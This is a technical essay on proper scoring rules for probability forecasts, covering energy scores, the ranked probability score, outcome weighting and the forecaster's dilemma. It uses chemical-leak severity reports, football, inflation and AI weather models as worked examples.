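| 1 | 5.03 | 6.23 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 17.3 | 23.3 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 86.5 | 1.46 |

At β = 2 the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. It reduces to the squared difference between the report's average severity and the actual severity, so any two reports with the same average get the same score. If the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the average severity is 1.6. A report of 80% "minor" and 20% "serious" also averages 1.6. It gives zero probability to a catastrophe that has a 5% chance, yet its expected score is 9.94, the same as for a report of the true probabilities.

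The score is not proper when the exponent on the distance is above 2. The earlier example used an exponent of 3, since its distances of 1, 1 and 8 are the cubes of the gaps on the scale 0, 1, 2.

### Deaths and money

A leak can kill people, cost money, or both. The energy score can treat each outcome as a point with two coordinates, such as deaths and millions of dollars, and use the straight-line distance between points. An incident with 3 deaths and $4 million of damage is then 5 units from an incident with neither.

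That number depends on the units. Recording the damage in dollars instead of millions of dollars would make the deaths almost irrelevant. Rescaling every coordinate by the same factor only multiplies the score by a constant, but rescaling just one changes the rankings. The evaluator therefore has to choose an exchange rate between deaths and money, and keeping the database's units also sets one.

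In exchange, the energy score reflects how accurately a report describes which harms occur together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no harm and a 50% chance of one death together with $1 million of damage. The honest report has an expected score of 0.354. A report that gives each harm a 50% chance but treats them as independent has a worse expected score, 0.427. Adding two separate CRPSs, one for deaths and one for money, would give both reports an expected score of 0.5.

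The sum of the two CRPSs is a kernel score with "city-block" distance, which adds the gap in deaths to the gap in money. Waghmare and Ziegel include it in a family of strictly proper scores, but the tie at 0.5 shows that it is proper but not strictly proper. Using the largest gap as the distance is riskier, because by Gneiting and Raftery's conditions it can give a proper score for two kinds of harm, but not for three or more, whatever the exponent.

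The energy score can be fairly insensitive to links between coordinates, as Allen and colleagues report from earlier studies. Meteorologists sometimes add the variogram score, which compares the predicted gaps between coordinates with the gaps that occurred. It can't replace the energy score, because adding the same amount to every coordinate of a forecast leaves the gaps, and therefore the variogram score, unchanged. Weighting extremes is also harder with several coordinates. With one coordinate, the boundary weights determine how to stretch the scale, but Allen and colleagues know of no general method for several coordinates.

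### Scoring sampled answers

The energy score requires only samples from the reported distribution, so it is convenient for a language model that gives answers rather than probabilities. An evaluator can ask the model the same question many times, average the distances from its answers to the outcome, and subtract half the average distance between pairs of answers.

Suppose the severity values are 0 for "none", 1 for "minor", 4 for "serious" and 14 for "catastrophic". Five answers about the leak are "none", "none", "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic", and the leak proves serious. The answers are on average 4.2 from the outcome, and the ten pairs of answers are on average 6.4 apart. The estimated score is the first average minus half the second, or 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0.

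Waghmare and Ziegel give this estimate and note that it is unbiased, meaning that it equals the model's true score on average. Averaging over all 25 ordered pairs instead is an easy mistake. It includes each answer paired with itself at distance zero, which lowers the average distance between answers to 5.12 and raises the score to 1.64. With five answers, this version gives a model only 80% of the credit it should get for its spread, so training on it would push the model towards answers that are too similar. With a single answer per question there are no pairs, so the score is just the distance to the outcome, which rewards a model for always giving its median answer.

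### Outcomes that form a network

Some harms have no natural order or coordinates. A leak might injure workers, kill workers, poison a river or contaminate groundwater, and the first two are more alike than either is like the others. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) presents kernel scores for such outcomes, treating them as nodes of a graph with links between similar ones.

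Hilfiker and colleagues' Resistance score treats each link between outcomes as a one-unit resistor and uses the resistance between two outcomes as their distance. Extra routes lower the resistance, so well-connected outcomes count as close. If the outcomes form a single chain, the resistance is the number of links, and the score equals the RPS. If every outcome is linked to every other, the score is the Brier score divided by the number of outcomes. Hilfiker and colleagues believe they are the first to connect the RPS and the Brier score in this way. Their results also hold for weighted links, so a chain of resistors of 1, 3 and 10 units gives the severity-weighted score above.

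They also propose a Diffusion score with an adjustable setting, τ. At τ = 0 it is the Brier score. As τ grows, the score depends more on how much probability is in the right cluster of outcomes and less on how much is on the right outcome within that cluster. It is strictly proper at every finite τ.

In one test, Hilfiker and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a network of 34 people and scored four estimates of who had started it, two of which were overconfident. A common measure in this field, the distance from an estimate's top guess to the true source, rated both overconfident estimates as highly as the best of the four. Every strictly proper score, including the Brier score, ranked them last. The Resistance score also separated the two from each other more clearly (0.401 and 0.434) than the Brier score did (0.944 and 0.968).

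They then scored ten image classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection whose 1,000 categories form a tree. The Resistance score ranked the classifiers almost exactly as the Brier score did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so it would have added little for someone who only wanted to know which classifier was best overall. A popular but improper measure, which averages the tree distance of a classifier's top five guesses, did much worse. It ranked ResNet-50 last, although that classifier came third of ten on both error rate and Resistance score.

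The proper scores could rank classifiers differently on a single image. For a photograph of a tabby cat, ResNet-50 gave "tabby" a probability of 0.585, while another classifier, Swin-Tiny, gave it 0.308 and gave its highest probability to "tiger cat". ResNet-50 had the better Brier score, 0.220 against 0.748. Swin-Tiny had the better Resistance score, 1.018 against 1.371, because it put about 83% of its probability on cats of some kind, compared with 70% for ResNet-50.

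Hilfiker and colleagues leave directed graphs, in which a link can run one way only, for future work. Ignoring the directions is one workaround, but they point out that this loses the directional information.

### Why the distance must be the same in both directions

An energy score stops rewarding honest reports if its distances are one-way, meaning that they depend on the direction of the error. This happens, for example, if we set the distance to 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm in order to punish misses more.

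Take a yes-or-no event with true probability q and a report of p. Let the distance be a when the draw is "no" and the event happens (a miss), and b when the draw is "yes" and it doesn't (a false alarm). Two draws from the report differ in one direction or the other with probability p(1 − p) each, so their average distance is (a + b)p(1 − p). The expected score is

qa(1 − p) + (1 − q)bp − ½(a + b)p(1 − p).

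Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = q + (a − b) / (2(a + b)).

The best report differs from the model's probability q by the same amount for every q, until the report reaches 0 or 1. With costs of 10 and 1, it is higher by 9/22, or about 0.41. A model that assigns an event a 10% probability therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 51%, and one that assigns 60% does best by reporting 100%. At q = 0.10, the honest report has an expected score of 0.495 and the 51% report has −0.425, where lower is better.

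No clever choice of distances for more than two outcomes avoids this. Split each distance into the average of its two directions, m(i, j), and half their difference, k(i, j) = ½(d(i, j) − d(j, i)). The half-differences cancel in the spread, which counts every pair both ways, but not in the distance from the outcome. A report p then does worse than honesty by

−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) m(i, j) + Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ) qⱼ k(i, j).

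Suppose every outcome has some chance of happening. If the errors shrink to a tenth of their size, the sum with m shrinks to a hundredth of its size, but the sum with k shrinks only to a tenth. The sum with k therefore determines the result when the errors are small, and reversing the errors reverses its sign. So unless that sum is zero, some slightly dishonest report scores better than the honest one.

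It is zero for all errors only if Σⱼ k(i, j)qⱼ is the same for every i. The q-weighted average of these sums is zero because k(i, j) = −k(j, i), so each sum must be zero. This holds for every q only if all the half-differences k(i, j) are zero, which means the distance is symmetric.

Averaging the two error weights makes the score reward honest reports again, but it removes the asymmetry. With a weight of 5.5 in both directions, the score is 5.5(p − y)², which is just a rescaled Brier score. Severity values don't restore the asymmetry either. In Hoessly's example, where a catastrophe has a 10% chance, a boundary weight of 10 multiplies the penalties for reporting 0% and 25% equally, so 0% still scores better than 25%.

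Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores for which reporting p when the truth is q is always penalised as much as reporting q when the truth is p. A proper score that penalises underestimates more than overestimates therefore cannot be a kernel score.

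## Should probability placed near the true outcome earn credit?

The ranked probability score (RPS) and most energy scores give forecasters credit for placing probability near the true outcome. Critics reply that the purpose of a score is to identify the better forecaster, and that credit for near misses makes this harder.

### The case for credit

People act on forecasts before they know the outcome, and preparing for one level of severity usually helps with the next. If a leak proves catastrophic, a plant manager who expected a serious leak will already have cleared the site, while a manager who expected no leak will have done nothing.

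Ordered levels also tend to divide an underlying quantity at arbitrary points. If "serious" starts at 10 tonnes, leaks of 9.9 and 10.1 tonnes fall into different levels, although they are almost the same size. A score that ignores order treats a forecaster who chose the wrong one of these two levels like one who expected no leak.

Whether closeness matters depends on what the outcomes are. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven imagines two colleagues who assign probabilities to three outcomes, the third of which occurs. The first colleague gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the outcomes are candidates for university president, the two colleagues were equally accurate, but if they are the exam grades A, B and C, the first colleague was closer, having put more probability on B, the grade next to C.

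In football, the argument for credit comes from a 2012 paper by Constantinou and Fenton, which helped make the RPS the most popular score for match forecasts. They argue that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In their most contentious example, the home team wins after these two forecasts:

| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
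| β | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

Constantinou and Fenton prefer α, although it assigned a lower probability to the actual result. One of their reasons is that α would have been more useful to a gambler betting against an away win.

### The case for scoring only what happened

A score is local if it depends only on the probability the report assigned to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is local, but the Brier score and the RPS are not.

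With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only strictly proper local score. To see why, suppose a smooth score charges f(p) when an outcome with reported probability p occurs. Take two outcomes with true probabilities x and y. If honesty is optimal, shifting a sliver of probability from one to the other must leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so

x f′(x) = y f′(y).

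With three or more outcomes, x and y can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so x f′(x) must be the same for every x. Calling that value −c gives f(x) = −c log x, plus a constant. With only two outcomes, y must be 1 − x, so x f′(x) only has to take the same value at x and 1 − x. This is a much weaker condition, which the Brier score also meets.

Edward Wheatcroft argues for locality in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*. A home win shows that a home win was possible, but it is almost no evidence of how likely a draw or an away win had been, so we have no grounds for rewarding the probability a forecaster gave to either. Wheatcroft adds that no single result can show which of two forecasts was better. If the home team really had a 90% chance of winning, a forecast of 90% was better than one of 100%, even if the home team won.

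The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, as Boero, Smith and Wallis note in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts* (2011). The Bayes factor measures how strongly the outcomes favour one forecaster's probabilities over the other's.

### Wheatcroft's football simulations

Wheatcroft tested how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The first experiment used five pairs of forecasts from Constantinou and Fenton. For each simulated match, the computer chose one forecast from the pair at random and drew the result from it. The "perfect" forecaster always reported the chosen forecast, and the "imperfect" one always reported the other. After n matches, Wheatcroft selected the forecaster with the better average under each score.

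The logarithmic score did best on four of the five pairs, though its lead on one was slight. On another of the four, it did worse in very short runs, probably because both forecasts gave a draw a probability of 0.3, so every draw left their logarithmic scores tied. On the fifth pair, the logarithmic and Brier scores did about equally well, and both did much better than the RPS.

The second experiment used bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches in five English leagues, converted into probabilities. The computer took one match's probabilities as the truth and drew a result from them. It then chose a rival forecast at random from those whose three probabilities differed from the true ones by less than a set limit on average, either 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. At the two smallest limits, the logarithmic score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS,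 and the gaps were widest in long runs. At the two larger limits, the logarithmic score still tended to be significantly better than the others, but the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly.

Wheatcroft plots the success rates as curves and does not list them, but the size of the gap is easy to work out for the pair on which the RPS did so badly. The last two rows show by how much each result favours α over β:

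| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast α | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Forecast β | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| RPS | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

Both forecasts gave a home win 0.60, so a home win is no evidence for either. The RPS nevertheless counts it in favour of α, which had more probability on the neighbouring draw. Over many matches these credits act as noise. By a normal approximation, the logarithmic score needs about 105 matches to pick the perfect forecaster 95% of the time, and the RPS needs about 170. (The Brier score makes the same picks as the logarithmic score here.)

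This is good evidence that credit for closeness can waste data. But the study's design nearly guaranteed that the logarithmic score would do best. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, no method can beat choosing the forecaster who gave the observed results the higher probability, and that is always the one with the better logarithmic score. Wheatcroft mostly leaves the more realistic comparison, between two imperfect forecasters, to future work.

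### Forecasts of UK inflation

Boero and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation from real forecasts. They used 36 quarterly surveys, from 1998 to 2006, in which the Bank of England asked outside forecasters about inflation two years ahead. The forecasters gave a probability for each of several ranges, usually six. Boero and colleagues first compared the survey average with the Bank's own forecasts (lower is better, and the p-values test whether the two forecasts were equally good):

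| Score | Survey average | Bank of England | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.17 |
| RPS | 0.566 | 0.596 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic | 1.465 | 1.535 | 0.45 |

The survey ranks first on all three scores, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The evidence of a difference is weakest with the RPS.

The case for the RPS came from the 16 individuals who answered most regularly. Four of them made a combined 12 forecasts that gave zero probability to the range that occurred, which makes the logarithmic score infinite. The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability, but the choice of minimum can decide the ranking. One forecaster had five such zeros in 36 forecasts, so lowering the minimum from 0.01 to 0.001 would worsen that forecaster's average logarithmic score by 0.32, more than four times the gap between the survey and the Bank.

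The Brier score can handle zeros, but it gave four of this forecaster's failures almost the same score, between 1.50 and 1.58. The RPS separated them clearly by how far the probability had been from actual inflation. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) describes this as better discriminatory power, which is true in the sense that the RPS reflects differences that the Brier score misses. But Boero and colleagues judged the RPS's ranking correct by looking at where the probability lay, which presupposes that closeness matters. Unlike Wheatcroft, they had no independent way to know which forecaster was better.

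### Can an honest score reward closeness to the truth?

Some philosophers doubt that a proper score can adequately reward probability placed close to the truth. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, starts from a principle called Proximity. Under this principle, a report's score must not get worse if all its probability is moved to whichever outcome is closest to the truth among those to which it already gave some probability.

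Suppose the weather turns out hot and rainy. One forecaster was certain it would be hot and dry. Another gave a 50% chance to hot and dry and a 50% chance to cold and rainy. Each of these possibilities is wrong about one thing, so Proximity requires the first forecaster to score at least as well as the second. But if we add up the Brier scores for "hot" and "rainy", where lower is better, the first forecaster gets 0 + 1 = 1 and the second gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

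Oddie proves that changing the weights or the penalty does not help. The theorem covers scores that add up weighted penalties for the probabilities of individual statements about the outcome, such as "hot" or "hot and rainy". The main step is that any proper score of this kind penalizes a probability of one half less than half as much as complete error. Two half-errors therefore receive a smaller total penalty than one complete error. Oddie leaves open whether a score that isn't such a sum could avoid this result.

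The RPS fails Proximity too. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, uses a solar system with three planets. A report of 100% for four planets has an RPS of 1. A report of 50% for two planets and 50% for four has an RPS of 0.5, although both reports put all their probability on numbers that are off by one.

The first part of the energy-score formula, the average distance from the outcome, always satisfies Proximity, because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest distance in it. Both planet reports have an average distance of 1. The second part subtracts half the report's spread, which is 0 for the first report and 0.5 for the second. The RPS needs this second part to reward honest reporting, but subtracting it also makes the RPS violate Proximity.

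That is probably not a serious loss, because Proximity does not seem to be a good principle. Dunn (2018) argues in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that Proximity rewards overcommitment to a single false hypothesis. The forecaster who was certain of four planets had ruled out every other number, while the other was at least unsure. The usual definition of sensitivity to distance does not rank these two reports, because each is worse than the other at one boundary. The RPS does satisfy Proximity when all of a report's probability lies on one side of the outcome, which is always the case when the outcome is the most severe level.

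Schoenfield proposes a weaker requirement, that a report with more probability near the truth should score better, all else being equal. The RPS meets this requirement when probability moves within one side of the outcome, but it can fail when probability moves from one side to the other. Suppose again that there are three planets, and a report gives 0.91 to one planet, 0.01 to two, 0.03 to four and 0.05 to five. Swapping the 0.01 and the 0.05 moves probability closer to the truth, but it worsens the RPS from 1.68 to 1.75 because the report becomes more lopsided. Schoenfield shows that a score of this type depends on the probability of the true outcome, on closeness and on how evenly the report spreads its errors.

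McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* removes the restriction to one side. Its method merges two outcomes into one, takes the logarithmic score of the shorter list, repeats this for every pair, and adds up the results with larger weights for closer pairs. The sum is strictly proper for any finite set of outcomes and any symmetric distances between them. If the true outcome has some probability, swapping a larger probability on a farther outcome with a smaller one on a nearer outcome always improves the score. For example, after a catastrophe, the earlier leak reports A and B tie under the ordinary logarithmic score but get 2.25 and 2.42 under this method with weights of 1/(1 + distance).

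An honest score can therefore reward closeness, though not in every way one might like. Douven proves that one tempting method fails, namely multiplying each squared error in the Brier score by a weight that grows with the distance from the true outcome. Under one such rule, a teacher who believes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for grades A, B and C gets a better expected score by reporting about 0.15, 0.55 and 0.31. (The debate continues: Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified account of closeness and accuracy against Oddie.)

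### Detecting skill and measuring usefulness

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two aims as one. Wheatcroft wants to find the forecaster whose probabilities are right, using as few cases as possible, while the plant manager wants the forecasts that lead to the best decisions. Every strictly proper score will eventually rank an exactly right forecaster first, though some scores need more cases than others, but if all the forecasters are wrong, different scores can rank them differently no matter how many cases are used.

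Suppose the true probabilities for a type of leak are again 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Two systems always report the following, and the last three columns show how much worse than honesty each does on average:

| System | None | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic | Logarithmic | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.0300 |

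The logarithmic and Brier scores rank D first, while the RPS ranks C first. C moves probability only between two neighbouring levels, so its only error is in the chance of "serious or worse" (0.35 instead of 0.20). D moves probability from the bottom of the scale to the top, so it overstates the risk by 0.10 at every boundary. If the plant evacuates the neighbourhood whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%, using D will cause a needless evacuation every time and using C never will. But if the only decision is whether to call a repair crew when the chance of "serious or worse" exceeds 32%, D is the better guide, because its 0.30 is correctly below the threshold and C's 0.35 is above it.

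Machete shows that the logarithmic score isn't neutral either, because for a yes-or-no event it favours errors towards uncertainty. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.6 gets a better expected score than a report of 0.8, while the Brier score rates the two equally.

Usefulness also depends on what people want to know. In an example from Dunn, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to an evening with both rain and wind, and 0.3 each to rain only, wind only and neither. The forecaster then rules out "neither" and scales up the other three probabilities to sum to 1. The evening turns out rainy and windy. The probabilities of rain and of wind have both risen from 0.4 to 0.57, an improvement for anyone who wants to know about rain and wind separately. But the probability of "both or neither" has fallen from 0.4 to 0.14, so the forecast is worse for anyone who cares about that.

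For a gambler betting against an away win, Wheatcroft suggests turning the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast of an away win and scoring that separately. This is sensible for someone with a single decision. A plant manager may have a different decision at each boundary between outcome categories: whether to send a crew, clear the site or evacuate the neighbourhood. The RPS scores the forecasts for all of those decisions at once.

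## Why does weighting errors by what happened distort the reports?

Boundary weights and severity values make a score stricter about grave levels, but they penalise misses and false alarms equally. An evaluator who fears misses more might keep the score and multiply it by a large number whenever the outcome was grave. This method, called outcome weighting, seems to work at first. In Hoessly's example, a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and the Brier score is multiplied by 10 whenever it happens. The expected score is then 1.00 for a report of 0% and 0.62 for a report of 25%, so the report of 25% now scores better than the one that rules the catastrophe out.

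But the honest report of 10% now has an expected score of 0.82, which is also worse than the 25% report's. A report of 53% has the best expected score, 0.47.

### The best report under outcome weights

Let wⱼ be a positive weight for level j, and let S(p, j) be any strictly proper score for the report p when level j occurs. If the true probabilities are q, the expected weighted score is

Σⱼ qⱼ wⱼ S(p, j).

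Let W = Σₖ qₖwₖ be the total of the products, and let rⱼ = qⱼwⱼ / W, so that the r's add up to 1. The expected score is then

W × Σⱼ rⱼ S(p, j).

W does not depend on the report, so the best report is the one that minimises the sum. The sum is the expected score under S when the true probabilities are r, and because S is strictly proper, only p = r minimises it. The best report is therefore the true distribution with each probability multiplied by its level's weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This report matches the true distribution for every q only if all the weights are equal.

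Here is the calculation for a leak that is unlikely to be serious:

| Level | True probability | Weight | Product | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Minor | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Serious | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Catastrophic | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A system that optimises this score will report a 40% probability for a catastrophe whose true probability is 2%. With the Brier score as the base, the honest report has an expected score of 2.60 and the distorted report has 1.78, where lower is better. Switching to the ranked probability score (RPS) or the logarithmic score would not remove the distortion, because the proof requires only that S be strictly proper.

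The weights multiply the odds between levels. The true odds of "catastrophic" against "none" are 1 to 35, but the reported odds are 10 to 7, which is 50 times higher. For a yes-or-no event with weights of 50 and 1, a true probability of 0.1% is reported as 4.8%, and 10% is reported as 85%. One-way distances in an energy score instead shift a yes-or-no report by a fixed amount.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, warned economists that a then-recent test for comparing forecasts had this problem. The test multiplied the logarithmic score by a weight on the outcome, so forecasters could improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. Their result covers outcomes on a continuous scale, where the best report is the true probability density multiplied by the weight and rescaled.

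### The forecaster's dilemma

The most extreme outcome weights are 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else. People apply these weights whenever they judge forecasters only after something terrible has happened. The report that scores best then gives disaster a probability of 100%, however unlikely it is. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem. Forecasters judged this way can either report honestly and look incompetent when disaster strikes, or predict disaster every time.

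After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, for example, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had by then been reduced to two years. A fair test of earthquake forecasts would also count the many times when no earthquake followed.

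Lerch and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part, with an overall standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the spread of the rest. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" took the perfect forecast and added 2.5 to it every time. These are their average scores, first on all outcomes and then on roughly the highest 5%:

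| Forecaster | CRPS, all | Logarithmic, all | CRPS, top 5% | Logarithmic, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on extreme outcomes. An outcome in the top 5% is usually high largely because of the random part, which nobody could have predicted. In those cases the centre of the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to foresee, probably including most catastrophes.

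An evaluator can safely check calibration by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. For example, they can collect every incident for which a system reported at least a 20% chance of catastrophe and count how many became catastrophic. But they shouldn't use that group to rank systems, because a system could keep a difficult case out of it by reporting 19%.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

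The dilemma has affected a current debate about whether AI weather models can predict extremes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The models predicted temperatures and wind speeds in 2022, one to ten days ahead, as single numbers rather than probabilities. For record-breaking heat over land, their errors were very different:

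| Model | Records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Records predicted per record that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When Biegert and colleagues averaged squared error over only records that occurred, HRES was generally the best model for heat, cold and wind. This reproduced the main finding of an earlier study that had judged AI models less capable at extremes. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES fell behind all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

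The second ranking doesn't prove that the AI models are better, because its score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. The score also suits models trained on squared error, as AI weather models often are. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration, since HRES predicts records readily and the AI models rarely do.

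Training on an outcome-weighted score can make a model predict extremes too often. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, fitted models that correct the UK Met Office's two-day wind forecasts at 124 weather stations. They trained one version on the ordinary CRPS and another on the CRPS multiplied by a weight that was 1 for observed winds above the 90th percentile and shrank exponentially below it. On later data, the second version's CRPS was 26.3% better for the extreme winds that occurred. But its Brier score for whether the wind would be extreme was 18% worse, because it predicted extremes far too often.

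### Charging the average cost of a report

Another method scores a report by its average cost. Suppose the plant's managers decide that a forecast costs 1 for each level it is too high and 10 for each level it is too low. Let C(i, j) be the cost of forecasting level i when level j occurs. If a report gives probability pᵢ to each level i, its average cost when level j occurs is Σᵢ pᵢ C(i, j).

This score is improper too. Let cᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ C(i, j) be the expected cost of forecasting level i with certainty. The report's expected score is Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ, a weighted average of these costs, so it cannot be lower than the smallest cᵢ. The best strategy is therefore to put all the probability on the level with the smallest cᵢ.

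Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70 for "none", 0.20 for "minor", 0.08 for "serious" and 0.02 for "catastrophic". Reporting these probabilities honestly has an expected penalty of 3.52. Reporting 100% for a single level has an expected penalty of 4.20 for "none", 1.90 for "minor", 1.80 for "serious" and 2.58 for "catastrophic". A system trained on this score would therefore learn to report a 100% chance of a serious leak, although the true chance is 8%. "Serious" is a sensible level to prepare for, given these penalties, but a reader who took the 100% literally would be badly misled.

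If errors in both directions carry the same penalty per level, the best report puts all the probability on the median level. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) notes this for the equivalent score on a continuous scale. The energy score avoids this false certainty by subtracting half the report's spread.

Machine-learning researchers have found the same problem with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The distance between a report and the true probabilities is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. But in training, the true probabilities are unknown, and each case supplies only one outcome. All the report's probability must then move to that outcome, so the distance is the average cost. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and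 colleagues, 2017) proved that training on such samples can make a fully certain report optimal even when the outcome is uncertain.

They also trained neural networks to predict a song's year of release, from 1922 to 2011, as a probability distribution. Training on the average distance gave significantly worse results than training on the Cramér distance, which amounts to using the CRPS. The CRPS-trained network even had the lower average distance on new songs. So an improper score can be a poor training target even for someone who cares only about that score.

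Some training methods for language models include an average cost. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, the Numeric Integrity Token Loss, for models that write numbers digit by digit. One of its terms multiplies each digit's probability by that digit's distance from the correct one. The method adds this term and two others, with a weight of 2, to the usual training loss, the logarithmic score.

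The logarithmic part limits the distortion but does not remove it. Suppose two neighbouring digits have true probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the score combines only the distance term and the logarithmic score, a model scores best on average by reporting 9.6% for the less likely digit instead of 20%. This distortion does no harm in arithmetic, where the right digit is certain, but it would make a forecast of next year's prices overconfident.

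### Weights set before the outcome

Some weights do not distort the reports. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper. The constant can differ from one question to the next. For example, an evaluator may count a leak at a plant beside a city ten times as much as one at a plant in a desert. This multiplies the expected score of every possible report on the leak near the city by ten, so the honest report still has the best expected score.

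A question's weight must depend only on what is known before the outcome, and not on the report. For example, it can depend on how many people live near the plant, but not on how many died. Question weights can make a ranking depend more on the incidents with the most at stake. But because a weight multiplies the penalties for a miss and a false alarm equally, it cannot make a miss count more than a false alarm on the same question.

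An evaluator can also accidentally weight errors by outcome when choosing test cases. Suppose a test set contains every catastrophic leak on record but only one in fifty of the others. Catastrophes then count 50 times as much as they should. If 2% of all leaks are catastrophic, about half of those in the test set will be, and a system that honestly reports 2% will appear to underestimate the risk. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing incidents based on features in the first account, such as the chemical involved.

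### Dividing the weights out

A reader who knows the outcome weights can reverse their effect. The best report is proportional to the true probability times the weight, so dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 recovers the true probabilities. For the leak, dividing the reported 0.28, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.40 by their weights gives 0.28, 0.08, 0.032 and 0.008. Dividing these by their total, 0.40, gives the true probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02.

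Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this on a medical classifier. Developers often give a rare class a larger weight in training so that the model doesn't neglect it, and these class weights are outcome weights. Caplin and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled as pneumonia. They used the logarithmic score with three weightings of pneumonia against no pneumonia: equal, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. With the 99 to 1 weighting, the report with the best expected score for a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia is 50%.

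Only the equally weighted networks gave calibrated probabilities. The other two sets overstated the risk by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and dividing out the weights calibrated them too, without additional data. This correction may work less well for a single network, because Caplin and colleagues averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

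Dividing out the weights works only if the system has fully adapted to them. If a language model trained with the leak weights still reported its actual estimate of 2% for a catastrophe, the correction would reduce it to 0.05%, a dangerous understatement. An evaluator should therefore check the corrected probabilities against outcomes before relying on them.

Rounding can also lose information. Suppose errors on a yes-or-no event are weighted by 50 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. A model that reports whole percentages would then report 99% for any true probability from about 57% to 80%. For rare events, whole percentages can instead express differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the true probability.

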